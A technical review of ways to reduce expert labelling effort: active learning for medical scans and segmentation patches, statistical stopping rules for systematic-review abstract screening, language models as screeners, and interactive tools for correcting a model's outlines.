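If two versions of the model both give a scan a probability of 0.5, its BALD score is $1-1=0$. If one gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, their average is still 0.5, but the score is $1-0.29=0.71$ bits. Predictive entropy is calculated from the average, so it is the same for both scans. The BALD score is higher for the second scan because the two versions make fairly confident predictions that contradict each other.

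All of these formulas rate each scan separately, so ten almost identical scans get almost identical scores. Diversity-based methods instead compare scans with one another. Core-Set represents every scan by numbers from inside the neural network, and repeatedly selects the scan farthest from those already labelled or selected. BADGE combines diversity with uncertainty. It treats the model's best guess for each scan as the true label, calculates how training on that label would change the model, and selects scans that would cause large changes that differ from one another. In tests on five image collections, Lüth and colleagues found that BADGE never did worse than random choice.

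### Weak models, near-duplicates and rare classes

Entropy is a good guide to the value of a label only if the model's probabilities are roughly right, and after 20 labels they may be badly wrong. A model trained on no scans with small tumours may give every scan that contains one a 99% probability of being normal, which puts those scans at the bottom of the list for labelling.

Lüth and colleagues use the term "cold-start problem" to mean that active learning does worse than random choice, mostly when labels are few. *SUGFW+* (2026) uses "cold start active learning" for the task of choosing samples when the new data have no labels at all. One way to do this is to group the scans by their features in a pretrained model and draw the first batch from across the groups. *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026) starts with such groups, then also uses uncertainty to choose samples once there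 is a trained model.

Some failures that researchers blamed on cold start may have come from badly configured models. When Lüth and colleagues tuned a few training settings on the starting set, most query methods worked well with few labels, although predictive entropy still had problems. In one comparison, their tuned model reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels before any active learning, while a model in an earlier study had needed 1,000 labels.

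Near-duplicates are a particular problem in medical scans. If the model is unsure about one slice through a tumour, it will probably be unsure about the next, and labelling both takes twice as long without teaching it much more. The same happens with text. *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (Chen, Lask and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that finds medical problems, treatments and tests in clinical notes. Many sentences in these notes are just a drug and a dose, so the system groups similar sentences and picks at most one from each group per batch.

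When some classes are rare, active learning sometimes does very well and sometimes fails completely. Lüth and colleagues found that its advantage over random selection was generally larger when some classes were much rarer than others. *Named entity recognition of pharmacokinetic parameters in the scientific literature* reports a similar result for a task in which only 16.4% of randomly drawn sentences mentioned the drug measurements the researchers wanted. With 500 training sentences for each method, active learning's median F1 score, which accounts for both missed items and false alarms, was over 7% higher than that of random selection. But random selection is easy to beat when five sentences in six lack the measurements, and a keyword search might have achieved much of the same gain.

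Active learning can find more examples of a rare class if the model already gives that class some probability. If the model confidently mistakes the class for something else, the uncertainty formulas give those examples low scores, so they are unlikely to be chosen for labeling.

### Labels that take longer

Most experiments on active learning are simulations. The researchers already have all the labels, hide them, and reveal each one when the algorithm selects its example. This makes it easy to count labels but doesn't measure how long a person would need to produce them.

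Chen and colleagues first tested their active learning method in simulation, where it beat random selection when they measured labeling effort by the number of words. They then had two nurses label sentences for four half-hour sessions with random selection and, a week later, four with active learning. The system retrained in the background, so the nurses didn't have to wait. With the nurses, active learning did not reliably beat random selection. The sentences it chose contained more information but took longer to label, which offset much of the benefit.

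Two nurses are too few to show how often this happens. But the order of the sessions should have helped active learning, because both nurses had more practice by the time they used it.

### The validation paradox

A hospital can't easily find out which method would suit its own scans. To compare five methods, it would have to let each one choose 200 scans and have radiologists label them all. That could take up to 1,000 labels, when the aim was to need only 200. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox. In ordinary machine learning, a team can try many models on the same labelled data, but here each method needs different labels. The hospital therefore has to rely on results from other people's data.

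Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *How Many Labels Are Enough?*, propose a partial solution. They run each method for 15–30% of the planned budget, fit a curve to its accuracy so far, and extend the curve to predict how many labels the method will need to reach a target accuracy. They predicted that reaching 95% accuracy on brain-tumour scans would take 895 labels with BADGE, 1,800 with random choice and 3,099 with a diversity-based method called ProbCover.

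The reported savings of up to 82% come from comparing the recommended method with the worst one. Compared with random choice, the predicted savings on the four image collections were between 21% and 59%, which would still be worthwhile.

The pilot may require extra labels. Machnio and colleagues write that it doesn't, because each method can put the same pilot samples in its own order. But their experiment used the early part of each method's full run, in which the method had chosen from the whole pool. Nine pilots of that kind, each using 30% of the labeling budget, could use up to 2.7 times the full budget. The experiment doesn't show how good predictions from one shared pilot would be.

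### nnActive and the better random baseline

The choice of baseline matters even more in segmentation, where the expert marks which parts of an image belong to which organ or lesion. A 3D scan consists of voxels, or 3D pixels, and most of them are background that needs no outlining. Labeling whole scans would take far too long, so the algorithm can select small blocks, or patches, for the expert to label.

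In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 7,500 training runs on four public collections of scans. One collection has heart scans with three structures to outline, and another has brain scans with two parts of the hippocampus. The other two have abdominal scans, with kidneys, kidney tumours and cysts to outline in KiTS and 15 organs in AMOS. The researchers set three labelling budgets for each collection. For AMOS these were 200, 1,000 and 2,500 patches, and the largest covered about 3% of the voxels. They used a fifth of each budget for the starting set and another fifth for each later round.

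The study compared five active learning methods with three random baselines. The active learning methods were predictive entropy, BALD, and three variants that add random noise to the scores to make the choices more varied. Plain random sampling, one of the baselines, takes patches from anywhere. The strongest baseline takes a third of its patches from anywhere and the rest from around the structures of interest, or foreground. For each foreground patch, it picks a structure at random and centres the patch on the structure or its border, so a tiny adrenal gland comes up as often as the liver.

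This is a realistic alternative for many organs, because a person can find a liver at a glance, and drawing its outline is what takes the time. It is less realistic for small tumours, which can be hard to find in the first place. (In the experiment, the program located the foreground from the existing labels.)

Overall, the five active methods beat plain random sampling, but none reliably beat the strongest random baseline. Only predictive entropy beat that baseline more often than it lost to it, and only by a little. The AMOS results show how much the choice of baseline matters. The scores are Dice scores multiplied by 100. The Dice score measures the overlap between the model's outline $A$ and the expert's outline $B$ as $2|A\cap B|/(|A|+|B|)$. PowerBALD is the noisy version of BALD.

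| Patches labelled | Plain random | Predictive entropy | PowerBALD | Random, two thirds aimed at foreground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 36.4 | 39.2 | 56.2 | 71.1 |
| 1,000 | 56.2 | 62.1 | 73.0 | 80.7 |
| 2,500 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 80.5 | 83.8 |

With 1,000 patches, PowerBALD beats plain random sampling by 17 points but loses by 8 points to a method that chooses patches without a model and needs no retraining between rounds. Plain random sampling does badly because few of its patches contain the smaller organs, while the active methods probably struggle because they keep selecting patches from the same few organs. Some of the models never learned to find the adrenal glands and scored zero on them.

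Across the four collections, active learning beat the strongest baseline on KiTS and the hippocampus scans, roughly matched it on the heart scans, and did worst on AMOS. On KiTS, models trained mostly on foreground patches marked kidney or tumour where there was none, because they hadn't seen enough kinds of background. The active methods selected exactly those confusing background areas.

Lüth and colleagues also reviewed eight earlier studies of active learning on 3D medical images, and only one had tried an improved random baseline. Positive results in the other seven may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline.

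### Measuring effort by foreground

The earlier studies mostly measured labelling effort by the amount of image labelled. This can be very misleading, because a patch of air beside the patient has as many voxels as a patch through the pancreas. A radiologist can dismiss the air in a second, while the pancreas might take her several minutes. Predictive entropy tends to select a lot of foreground, so it can require few labelled voxels and still be the most work.

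The nnActive study therefore introduced a measure called foreground efficiency, written $\gamma$. It comes from fitting this curve to a method's results:

$$y(t)=y_{\text{full}}-(y_{\text{full}}-y_0)\,e^{-\gamma(t-t_0)}$$

Here $t$ is the share of all foreground voxels that the expert has labelled, and $y$ is the Dice score. Their values for the starting set are $t_0$ and $y_0$, and $y_{\text{full}}$ is the score of a model trained on all the labels. The gap between $y$ and $y_{\text{full}}$ halves whenever $t$ grows by $\ln 2/\gamma$, so a higher $\gamma$ means the model learns more from the same amount of labelled foreground.

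On the heart scans with the smallest budget, predictive entropy and its noisy version, PowerPE, both finished with a Dice score of about 86.5. Their efficiencies were roughly 26 and 48, so predictive entropy needed another 2.6% of the foreground to halve the gap, while PowerPE needed only 1.4%.

But plain random sampling had the highest efficiency, about 59, and the worst final score, 80.3. It selects so little foreground that even a modest improvement gives a high efficiency. Lüth and colleagues warn that the measure could be exploited in this way, and they use it only alongside the Dice score. The amount of foreground is also only a rough proxy for labelling time. A patch from the middle of the liver is all foreground but takes almost no work to label, and tools that draw an outline from a few clicks weaken the link further.

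So the study doesn't show how much expert time active learning saves compared with plain random sampling, if it saves any. For practitioners, it suggests that an improved random strategy may often be enough. Teams that do use active learning can get more out of it with longer training and smaller query sizes, but this takes more computing. The study covered only uncertainty-based methods, so its results don't show how Core-Set or BADGE would have performed.

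### ClaSP PE

Two months later, largely the same group published a method that did better in *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (Lüth, Traub and colleagues, 2026). Class-stratified scheduled power predictive entropy (ClaSP PE) makes two changes to predictive entropy, one to stop it from neglecting rare classes and the other to avoid near-duplicates.

The first change is a separate score for each class $c$:

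$$u_c(x)=p_c(x)\,u(x)$$

Here $u(x)$ is the entropy and $p_c(x)$ is the model's probability for the class. Suppose the model gives one spot a 50% probability of being liver and 50% of being background, for an entropy of 1 bit. It gives another spot 20% for adrenal gland and 80% for background, for an entropy of 0.72 bits. The liver spot ranks higher by ordinary predictive entropy, but in the adrenal ranking it scores 0 and the other spot scores $0.2\times0.72=0.14$. ClaSP PE chooses 66% of each query from these class rankings, divided equally among the classes, and the rest by ordinary entropy. This needs no extra labels, because the model's own predictions indicate which classes a patch might contain.

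The second change is random noise that fades over time. The method adds noise to the logarithm of each patch's score, and a setting $\beta$ controls how much:

$$\beta(t)=\exp\!\left[\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)\ln 1+\frac{t}{T}\ln 100\right]=100^{t/T}$$

In this formula, $t$ counts the rounds up to the last one, $T$. With this noise, the chance that a patch ranks first is proportional to its score raised to the power $\beta$. In the first round $\beta=1$, so a patch with twice the score of another is only twice as likely to rank first. Halfway through, $\beta=10$ and it is about 1,000 times as likely. By the end $\beta=100$, and the order is practically fixed. The queries are therefore varied early on, while the model is still poor, and later concentrate on the patches that are hard for it.

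The group tested ClaSP PE in 24 settings, covering every combination of the four nnActive collections, three budgets and two patch sizes. It had the best average score and was the only active method whose average beat the improved random baselines. On KiTS with 1,000 of the smaller patches, it reached a Dice score of 52.7, compared with 46.8 for predictive entropy and 36.5 for the strongest random baseline from nnActive. On the heart and hippocampus scans, the differences between methods were generally small.

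That baseline still significantly outperformed ClaSP PE in 19% of comparisons, nearly all on AMOS with few labels. These losses were again largely due to the adrenal glands. With 200 patches for 15 organs, there are fewer than 14 per organ, and a class ranking helps little if the model can't yet recognise the class. Longer training helped. When models trained for 200 passes through the data, ClaSP PE lost 60% of its AMOS comparisons with the baseline and won none. With 500 passes, it lost 32% and won 20%.

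The group had developed ClaSP PE on these four collections, so good results there could partly come from fitting the method to them. The group therefore fixed all the settings by written rules and ran the method on four new collections. The table gives the final Dice scores.

| Collection | Plain random | Random, two thirds aimed at foreground | Predictive entropy | ClaSP PE | Model trained on all labels |
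|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiTS (liver and liver tumours) | 52.4 | 50.1 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 77.3 |
| WORD (16 abdominal organs) | 78.0 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 80.7 |
| ToothFairy2 (42 structures of the teeth and jaws) | 64.3 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 72.6 |
| MAMA-MIA (breast tumours) | 58.2 | 45.1 | 64.7 | 68.6 | 71.0 |

ClaSP PE never did significantly worse than either random baseline and beat them in more than half of the comparisons. This is the best evidence so far that active learning can work on 3D medical scans without adjustment for each new task. It is weaker evidence that ClaSP PE's two changes to predictive entropy help, because plain predictive entropy did about as well on three of the four collections and ended slightly ahead on two.

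Random sampling that targets foreground, the baseline that was so hard to beat on AMOS, did worse than plain random sampling on both tumour collections. As on KiTS, the models may have needed more examples of non-tumour tissue. Targeting foreground makes sense for organs but can be a mistake for lesions, so a fair test needs both random baselines.

All of these results come from simulations with existing labels. Nobody timed a radiologist.

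### What a hospital team should do first

Before trying active learning, the team should have radiologists label a random set of scans to be used only for testing. Actively chosen scans are unusually difficult, so testing on them would distort the estimate of the model's accuracy. The team should then tune the model, starting from a pretrained one if possible. Lüth and colleagues found in a 2023 study of image classification that pretraining on unlabelled images generally improved results and reduced the benefit of active learning.

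The next step is a sensible random baseline, with every organ represented in the labelled patches if the task involves organs, or plenty of ordinary tissue if it involves tumours. If the model is good enough after that, the team doesn't need active learning.

ClaSP PE is reasonable to try on 3D scans. Its developers recommend at least five rounds, with 50 patches per class in each round, or 100 for classes that vary a lot, such as tumours. Patches should be about the size of a typical structure. About a third of the starting patches should definitely contain something to outline, spread across the classes.

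The team can check whether this is worthwhile without doubling its labeling budget. In each round, it selects half of the patches with ClaSP PE and the other half with the random baseline. The radiologist labels them in mixed order, without knowing how each was chosen, and the software records how long each one takes. The team trains one model on each half, plus the shared starting set, and compares the two on the test scans. The final model can use all the labels. The team shouldn't judge by the first round or two, because active learning tends to be weakest at the start.

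Active learning isn't worth continuing if, after several rounds, its model is no better than a model trained on randomly chosen patches for the same number of radiologist hours. Suppose the active model reaches the target with 300 patches that take four minutes each to label, and the random model needs 400 patches at two and a half minutes each. Active learning needs a quarter fewer labels, but it takes the radiologist 20 hours instead of 16 hours and 40 minutes, not counting retraining. The team should then choose the remaining patches at random.

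## Deciding when expert labelling can stop

The hospital's radiologists label scans to train a model, so they can stop once the model is good enough. Experts doing a systematic review need the labels themselves. They try to find every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and draw a conclusion from all of them. After searching databases, they screen the results by reading each title and abstract and labelling the paper relevant or irrelevant. They then read the relevant papers in full and decide which to include.

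Wallace, Trikalinos and colleagues (2010), in *Semi-automated screening of biomedical citations for systematic reviews*, report that reviewers typically screen 2,000 to 5,000 abstracts and include a few dozen studies at most. An experienced reviewer reads about two abstracts a minute, so 5,000 take roughly 40 hours, and guidelines usually call for two reviewers. Software can rank the promising abstracts first, but this saves reading only if the reviewers stop before the end of the list, and a study they never see could have changed the review's conclusion.

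### How software reorders the pile

ASReview, a free program presented in *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020), needs at least one relevant and one irrelevant abstract to start. Its original default method, which *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes, represents each abstract by its words, with more weight on rare ones. A simple statistical model then estimates how likely each unread abstract is to be relevant. The reviewer labels the top-ranked abstract, and the model retrains and reorders the rest. If she accepts a trial of a blood thinner, abstracts with similar wording move up.

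ASReview uses active learning, but it normally shows the reviewer the studies most likely to be relevant, because the purpose of screening is to find them. Most of the methods for choosing scans instead select cases that will improve the model.

Wallace and colleagues did use uncertainty, but not from the start. A review may cover several kinds of relevant study, and a model trained on only one kind can become very good at recognising it while missing the others. Their program therefore chose abstracts at random for labelling, and switched to uncertain ones only when the relevant abstracts it had found stopped becoming more varied. After enough labels, it classified the remaining abstracts, and the reviewer read only those it marked as relevant.

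### Recall and work saved

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of all relevant abstracts that the reviewer has found. Work saved over sampling compares the amount of reading with what a random order would require. If $U$ of $N$ abstracts are still unread when recall reaches $R$, then

$$\text{WSS@}R=\frac{U}{N}-(1-R)$$

Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant, and the reviewer has found 95 of the relevant ones after reading 3,000 abstracts. Recall is 95%, and 70% of the abstracts are unread. If she read them in random order, she would have to read about 95% of them to reach the same recall, which would leave 5% unread. The work saved at 95% recall is therefore $0.70-0.05=0.65$.

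Tests of automatic screeners more often report specificity, the share of irrelevant abstracts that the screener rejects. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that specificity equals work saved over sampling rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the example, 6,995 of the 9,900 irrelevant abstracts remain unread, so specificity is 71%.

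The reviewer can't calculate any of this while she is screening. She knows she has read 3,000 abstracts and found 95 relevant ones, but not that there are 100. She could have found the same 95 if there were 190, and her recall would then be 50%. Researchers can report work saved at 95% recall because they simulate screening on finished reviews with known totals. A new review needs a stopping rule that doesn't depend on knowing the total.

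### Reading a fixed share

Wallace and colleagues developed their method on two reviews, one about proton-beam therapy for cancer and one about chronic lung disease. In both, it found every eligible study once the reviewer had labelled half of the abstracts. They then tried stopping at that point on a third review, about micronutrients, and again missed no eligible studies and cut the reading by nearly half.

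The rule assumes that screening half the collection is enough for any topic and any model, but three reviews are too few to establish that. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, simulated screening on 21 collections of abstracts with a basic ranking model. For reviews of statins and of triptans, a class of migraine drugs, the model reached 95% recall only after about 80% of the abstracts had been screened.

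### Stopping after a run of irrelevant abstracts

Another common rule is to stop after, say, 50 irrelevant abstracts in a row, on the assumption that few relevant ones remain. However, such a run is evidence about the share of unread abstracts that are relevant, whereas recall depends on how many relevant ones are left. Suppose that 1% of the 7,000 unread abstracts are relevant and the model can't distinguish them from the others. There is about a 60% chance that the next 50 will all be irrelevant, and stopping then would miss 70 relevant abstracts. In a pile of 700 with the same share, stopping after the same run would miss only seven.

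Steijger, Thissen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, show that a stopping rule can end screening before many relevant studies have been found. They rescreened 4,690 abstracts from a finished review of AI for people with dementia, stopping once they had read at least 10% and then seen 50 irrelevant abstracts in a row. The default version of ASReview stopped after 830 abstracts and had found 16 of the review's 30 included studies. A more advanced model stopped after 798 and had found 21.

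They took those two conditions from a more cautious procedure by Boetje and van de Schoot (2024). *The SAFE procedure* also requires the reviewer to have found the key papers chosen in advance, and to have read at least twice as many abstracts as the estimated number of relevant ones. A different model then reorders the unread abstracts in case the first model missed relevant ones, and a second person looks through the rejected abstracts that seem most likely to be relevant. These checks should catch some of the misses, but they don't give the reviewer a figure for recall.

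### Testing a recall target

Estimating the number of relevant abstracts from a random sample at the start is an unreliable way to decide when to stop. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen consider a pile of 20,000 abstracts, 500 of them relevant, and a first sample of 1,000, which should contain about 25 relevant ones. If it contains 24, the estimate is 480, and a reviewer who stops at 95% of that has a true recall of only 91%. If it contains 30, the estimate is 600, and the reviewer reads the entire pile because 95% of 600 is 570, more than the number of relevant abstracts in it. They calculate that recall would end up below 95% in 48% of cases.

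Their own method puts the random sample at the end. The reviewer reads in ranked order for a while, then draws abstracts at random from the $N$ that are left. Let $K^*$ be the smallest number of relevant abstracts among those $N$ that would mean she had missed her target. If she draws $n$ abstracts and finds $k$ relevant ones, she calculates

$$p=P(X\le k),\qquad X\sim\text{Hypergeometric}(N,K^*,n)$$

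This is the probability of finding so few if $K^*$ relevant abstracts had been there. She can stop when it falls below 5%.

In the example, she has found 95 relevant abstracts and has 7,000 left to read. Six more relevant abstracts would make her recall 95/101, or 94%, so $K^*=6$. If her random draws contain nothing relevant, $p$ is roughly $(1-n/7000)^6$, which drops below 5% after about 2,750 draws. She would then have read 5,750 abstracts instead of 3,000. She will probably need to read even more, because five relevant abstracts really are left and 2,750 draws have only about an 8% chance of missing them all. If she finds one, she needs about 3,650 draws in total.

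Callaghan and Müller-Hansen ran each rule 100 times on every collection. They also tried a version of the test that treats the most recently read abstracts as if they were a random sample, instead of drawing one.

| Rule | Runs that missed 95% recall | Average share left unread |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Estimate from a first random sample | 40% | Most often nothing |
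| Test on a random sample of the unread pile | 3.3% | 15% |
| Same test on the latest abstracts in ranked order | 1.0% | 17% |

The ranked version did slightly better on both counts, but it assumes that abstracts the model ranks higher are at least as likely to be relevant as those it ranks lower. This assumption can fail if the model puts an unfamiliar kind of study at the bottom. The random version doesn't depend on the model, although both versions depend on the reviewer's labels being right. Neither calculation formally corrects for repeated testing, which makes a low $p$ more likely to occur by chance, but this did little harm in the simulations.

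Confirming that labelling can stop takes the most work when few studies are relevant. One software-engineering collection had 47 relevant abstracts among 5,999. When the reviewer had found 45 of them, she had to rule out three or more relevant abstracts among the 5,029 left, which takes about 3,200 random draws with none relevant. At the same stage of the proton-beam review, the reviewer had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369, which takes about 700 such draws.

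Of these rules, only the random test has a solid justification for a review that claims to be complete. In practice, reviewers are much less strict. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) found 96 published reviews and similar syntheses that had excluded records automatically, and 57 of them didn't state their stopping rule. In 2024, the handbook of Cochrane, a leading publisher of systematic reviews in health care, still didn't recommend stopping early (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*).

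A recall target may also be the wrong goal. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) traces the use of such targets to lawsuits, in which one side may have to hand over relevant documents to the other, and proposes weighing the cost of more reading against its likely value. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, stop when the studies found so far seem sufficient for a conclusion. On reviews of diagnostic tests, this greatly reduced the reading, and in most cases the conclusion matched the one drawn from all the evidence. That level of agreement may be enough for a quick overview but would not be for a treatment guideline.

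### Language models as screeners

A large language model can apply written criteria to abstracts without any labelled examples. It can label every abstract, so the reviewers have to decide whether anyone needs to read the ones it rejects.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports the strongest results. Its system, otto-SR, screened 32,357 records from five reviews. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, chose a harder task, a psychology review of how people interpret each other's gaze. Aigner and colleagues tested a small, older model on six medical reviews, on topics from pancreatic surgery to drugs for attention deficit disorder, and compared its performance with published figures for single human reviewers.

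| Reviews | Screener | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five earlier reviews | otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| | Graduate-level researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% |
| Meaning of gaze | GPT-5.4 | 82.6% | 62.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 | 83.9% | 41.6% |
| | One reviewer | 82.9% | 67.2% |
| | Team of four assistants | 82.3% | 61.7% |
| Six medical reviews | Llama 3.1 (8B), average | About 86% | Below 79% |
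| | Single reviewers, published figures | 86% | 79% |

Human screeners also miss many eligible studies, so matching their performance is a lower standard than it sounds. otto-SR easily exceeded it. It also repeated 12 Cochrane reviews, in two days according to Cao, and found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64. After two people had checked the discrepancies, two reviews gained statistically significant results in the new analyses and a third lost significance.

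On gaze, the models only matched people. A study can use eye tracking without being about the social meaning of gaze, and the abstract often doesn't make the difference clear. The lone reviewer and the team agreed on just 73% of the records, about as often as the reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4 (71%). All of these sensitivities are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers could confirm eligibility only for papers that at least one of the main screeners had kept, so an eligible study that all of them rejected doesn't count as a miss.

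The set-up affected the results as much as the choice of model did. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 82.6% when it received the records in files of about 100, but 66.8% when it received all 1,131 at once. When Figalová and colleagues repeated the run with the smaller files, the totals barely changed, but 94 records got a different decision, including 29 eligible studies that only one of the two runs kept.

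Results also vary by topic and model in other studies. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* (2026), which covered treatments, observational studies designed to imitate trials, and health economics, two models had sensitivities of at least 90% on every review, while a third ranged from 77% to 89%. Two locally run models in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) had sensitivities of only 67.5% and 80%. A model's good result on someone else's review is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on a new one.

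### What is left for the reviewer

When language models screen abstracts, people can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accept an automatic label only when ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude agree on it. This catches errors that only one model makes, but not errors that all three share, so someone should still check the abstracts that the models exclude.

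A small check can find no errors even when there are many. For *Effects of Second-Generation Long-Acting Injectable Antipsychotics on Brain Structure in Schizophrenia* (2026), Claude proposed rejecting 663 of 687 records. The reviewers rescreened a random 66 of the rejections and agreed with all of them. But even if Claude had wrongly rejected 27 records, more than the 24 it proposed keeping, a sample of that size would miss all 27 more than 5% of the time. To rule out three or more errors with 95% confidence, the reviewers would have had to check about 420 rejections without finding an error.

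A test sample labelled before the model starts can also mislead when relevant items are rare. The protocol for *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response* (2026) has two people label random batches of 300 abstracts, and adjusts the model's instructions until it agrees with them at least 98% of the time. If only 2% of the abstracts are relevant, a model that rejects every abstract would reach 98% agreement and pass.

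The team should instead count how many of the relevant abstracts the model keeps. If it keeps 30 out of 30, the team can be 95% confident that its sensitivity is above 90%. But when one abstract in 100 is relevant, the team has to label about 3,000 to find 30, as many as the reviewer in the earlier example read to find 95 studies. That is a lot of labelling for a one-off review, but it makes more sense for a review that the team will keep updating with the same model and instructions.

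### Counting hours as well as labels

Abstracts near the top of a ranked list can take longer to judge. In the dementia review, manual screening took 19 hours, or about 15 seconds per abstract. Screening took 4.3 hours with ASReview's default model, or 19 seconds per abstract, and 5.5 hours with the advanced model, or 25 seconds per abstract. The advanced model cut the number of abstracts screened by 83% but the screening time by only 71%.

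The effect was much larger for the two nurses in Chen and colleagues' experiment. In two hours, each nurse labelled about 650 randomly chosen sentences, but only about 235 that active learning had chosen. The sentences chosen by active learning were more than twice as long and contained almost three times as many medical terms to mark. Random choice produced a slightly better model from one nurse's labels (an F1 score of 0.680 against 0.666), while active learning produced a slightly better model from the other's (0.691 against 0.682).

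Software can also make each label quicker to produce. *Markup* (2021) reports that, in a small test with two annotators, suggested labels cut the average time to label a set of clinic letters from roughly 48 minutes to 37.

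## Letting experts correct and compare a model's outputs

A suggested label saves time only if the expert can correct it faster than she could produce one herself. That depends on which kinds of corrections the software accepts. A radiologist might fix an outline with a click, ask for two groups to be merged, or point out that the model reached the right answer for a bad reason. Some outputs, such as a proposed treatment, have no single correct version, but she can still say which of two she prefers.

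### Splitting and merging groups

The split-and-merge method that Holzinger describes comes from *Local algorithms for interactive clustering* (Awasthi, Balcan and Voevodski, 2013). The user names groups to split or merge, and the algorithm may move only the items in those groups. She doesn't say where each item should go, because working that out would mean reading through all of them.

Suppose a hospital manager wants to group six patients by length of stay, and they stayed 1, 2, 4, 10, 12 and 20 days. The software first builds a tree by repeatedly joining the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. It joins 1 with 2, then 10 with 12, then adds 4 to the first pair. Next it joins those two groups to each other, and it adds 20 last. The manager never sees this tree. She sees a clustering that other software produced, and corrects it in two steps:

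| Request | Groups afterwards (days in hospital) |
|---|---|
| None yet | {1, 2}, {4, 10, 12}, {20} |
| Split {4, 10, 12} | {1, 2}, {4}, {10, 12}, {20} |
| Merge {1, 2} and {4} | {1, 2, 4}, {10, 12}, {20} |

For the split, the algorithm finds the point in the tree where the three patients first separate, which puts the 4-day patient on one side. For the merge, it looks for the smallest branch that contains enough of both groups. The 20-day patient does not move in either step.

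"Enough" means that the manager can ask for a merge when most, but not all, of the patients in each group belong together. If that share is always above two thirds, a version of the algorithm needs at most twice as many requests as there are wrongly grouped pairs of patients. Here that limit is eight, and she needed two requests. But the proof assumes that the tree fits the grouping she has in mind. If she wanted to group patients by diagnosis, a tree built from length of stay would keep splitting them in the wrong places.

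Awasthi and colleagues tested the splitting method on Google's business listings, where operators handle complaints about errors, such as a listing that shows one firm's name with another's address. The method correctly split 19 of 20 groups that mixed several businesses, while the best of three standard methods correctly split 13.

They tested the whole procedure on sets of about 300 posts from 20 online forums, with a program making random valid requests in place of a user. In the easiest version, they removed the 80 posts that fitted their forums worst and misplaced about 5% of the rest. The algorithm then often needed fewer than 100 requests. But only about ten posts were in the wrong group, so anyone who knew which ones could have moved them in about ten steps. Split and merge requests make more sense for groups too large to read, where a user can see that something is wrong without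 knowing which items are responsible.

### From a click to a revised outline

In segmentation, the expert can see exactly where the model went wrong, but redrawing a tumour on dozens of slices is slow. Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues (2025), in *nnInteractive*, present a free tool that turns a mark on one slice into a three-dimensional outline, or mask. It works like this:

1. The radiologist clicks on the tumour, scribbles on it, or draws a box or a loose loop around it.
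2. The software stores her mark as an extra image aligned with the scan. Marks that mean "include this" and marks that mean "exclude this" go into separate images. A click becomes a small, soft-edged ball.
3. A neural network takes in the scan, the marks and the current mask, if there is one, and predicts which voxels belong to the target. For a small structure this takes up to 0.2 seconds on a fast graphics card. If the mask runs into the edge of the region the network is processing, the software zooms out and tries again.
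4. The radiologist checks the result. She adds an "include" mark where the mask has missed part of the tumour, or an "exclude" mark where it has spilled into healthy tissue.
5. The software multiplies the strength of the older marks by 0.9, so that the newest counts most, and runs the network again. They repeat this until she accepts the mask.

Someone who clicks on a liver tumour might mean the tumour or the whole liver, so the developers trained the network on several versions of such labels. A second mark usually makes the intention clear. In simulations on scans the network hadn't seen, loops worked best and single clicks worst.

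Clicking works less well when there are many targets or when a target doesn't show up on the scan. Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, point out that a patient may have dozens of brain metastases, each needing its own mark. Radiotherapy also has to treat tissue around a tumour that may contain cancer cells too few to show up on a scan. A doctor uses the tumour's stage, earlier surgery and the usual routes of spread to infer how far this "clinical target volume" extends, and can't convey that by clicking on a visible edge. Some newer models accept written instructions instead. Buchner and colleagues tried one called VoxTell, which outlined metastases well but failed to add a safety margin around them. Most clinics still use older tools that outline a fixed list of structures.

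### How much time the tools save

Several groups have timed doctors with and without tools for correcting a model's output. *IMVS* (Reen, Borkar and Mahapatra, 2026) timed nine residents using its own tool and seven others, including nnInteractive, on eight collections of scans. It also timed a sensible manual method, in which the resident copies the outline from the previous slice and edits it. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews earlier studies, including one of RootPainter3D, a program that retrained its model while a physician outlined 933 hearts. In *Merlin Plus* (Bassi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist outlined the tumours on 20 scans twice, once by hand and once by correcting a model's masks.

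| Study and tool | Users | Task | Minutes by hand | Minutes with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isensee and colleagues, nnInteractive | Radiologist with the tool; resident and specialist by hand | 12 tumours | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| Reen and colleagues, nnInteractive | Nine residents | Pancreas scans | 5.3 | 0.6 (4 interactions) |
| Reen and colleagues, nnInteractive | Nine residents | Liver blood vessels | 61.9 | 11.0 (23 interactions) |
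| Sporring, on RootPainter3D | One physician | Last ten hearts | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Bassi and colleagues, model-drawn masks | One radiologist | Tumours up to 2 cm | 16 | 3 |
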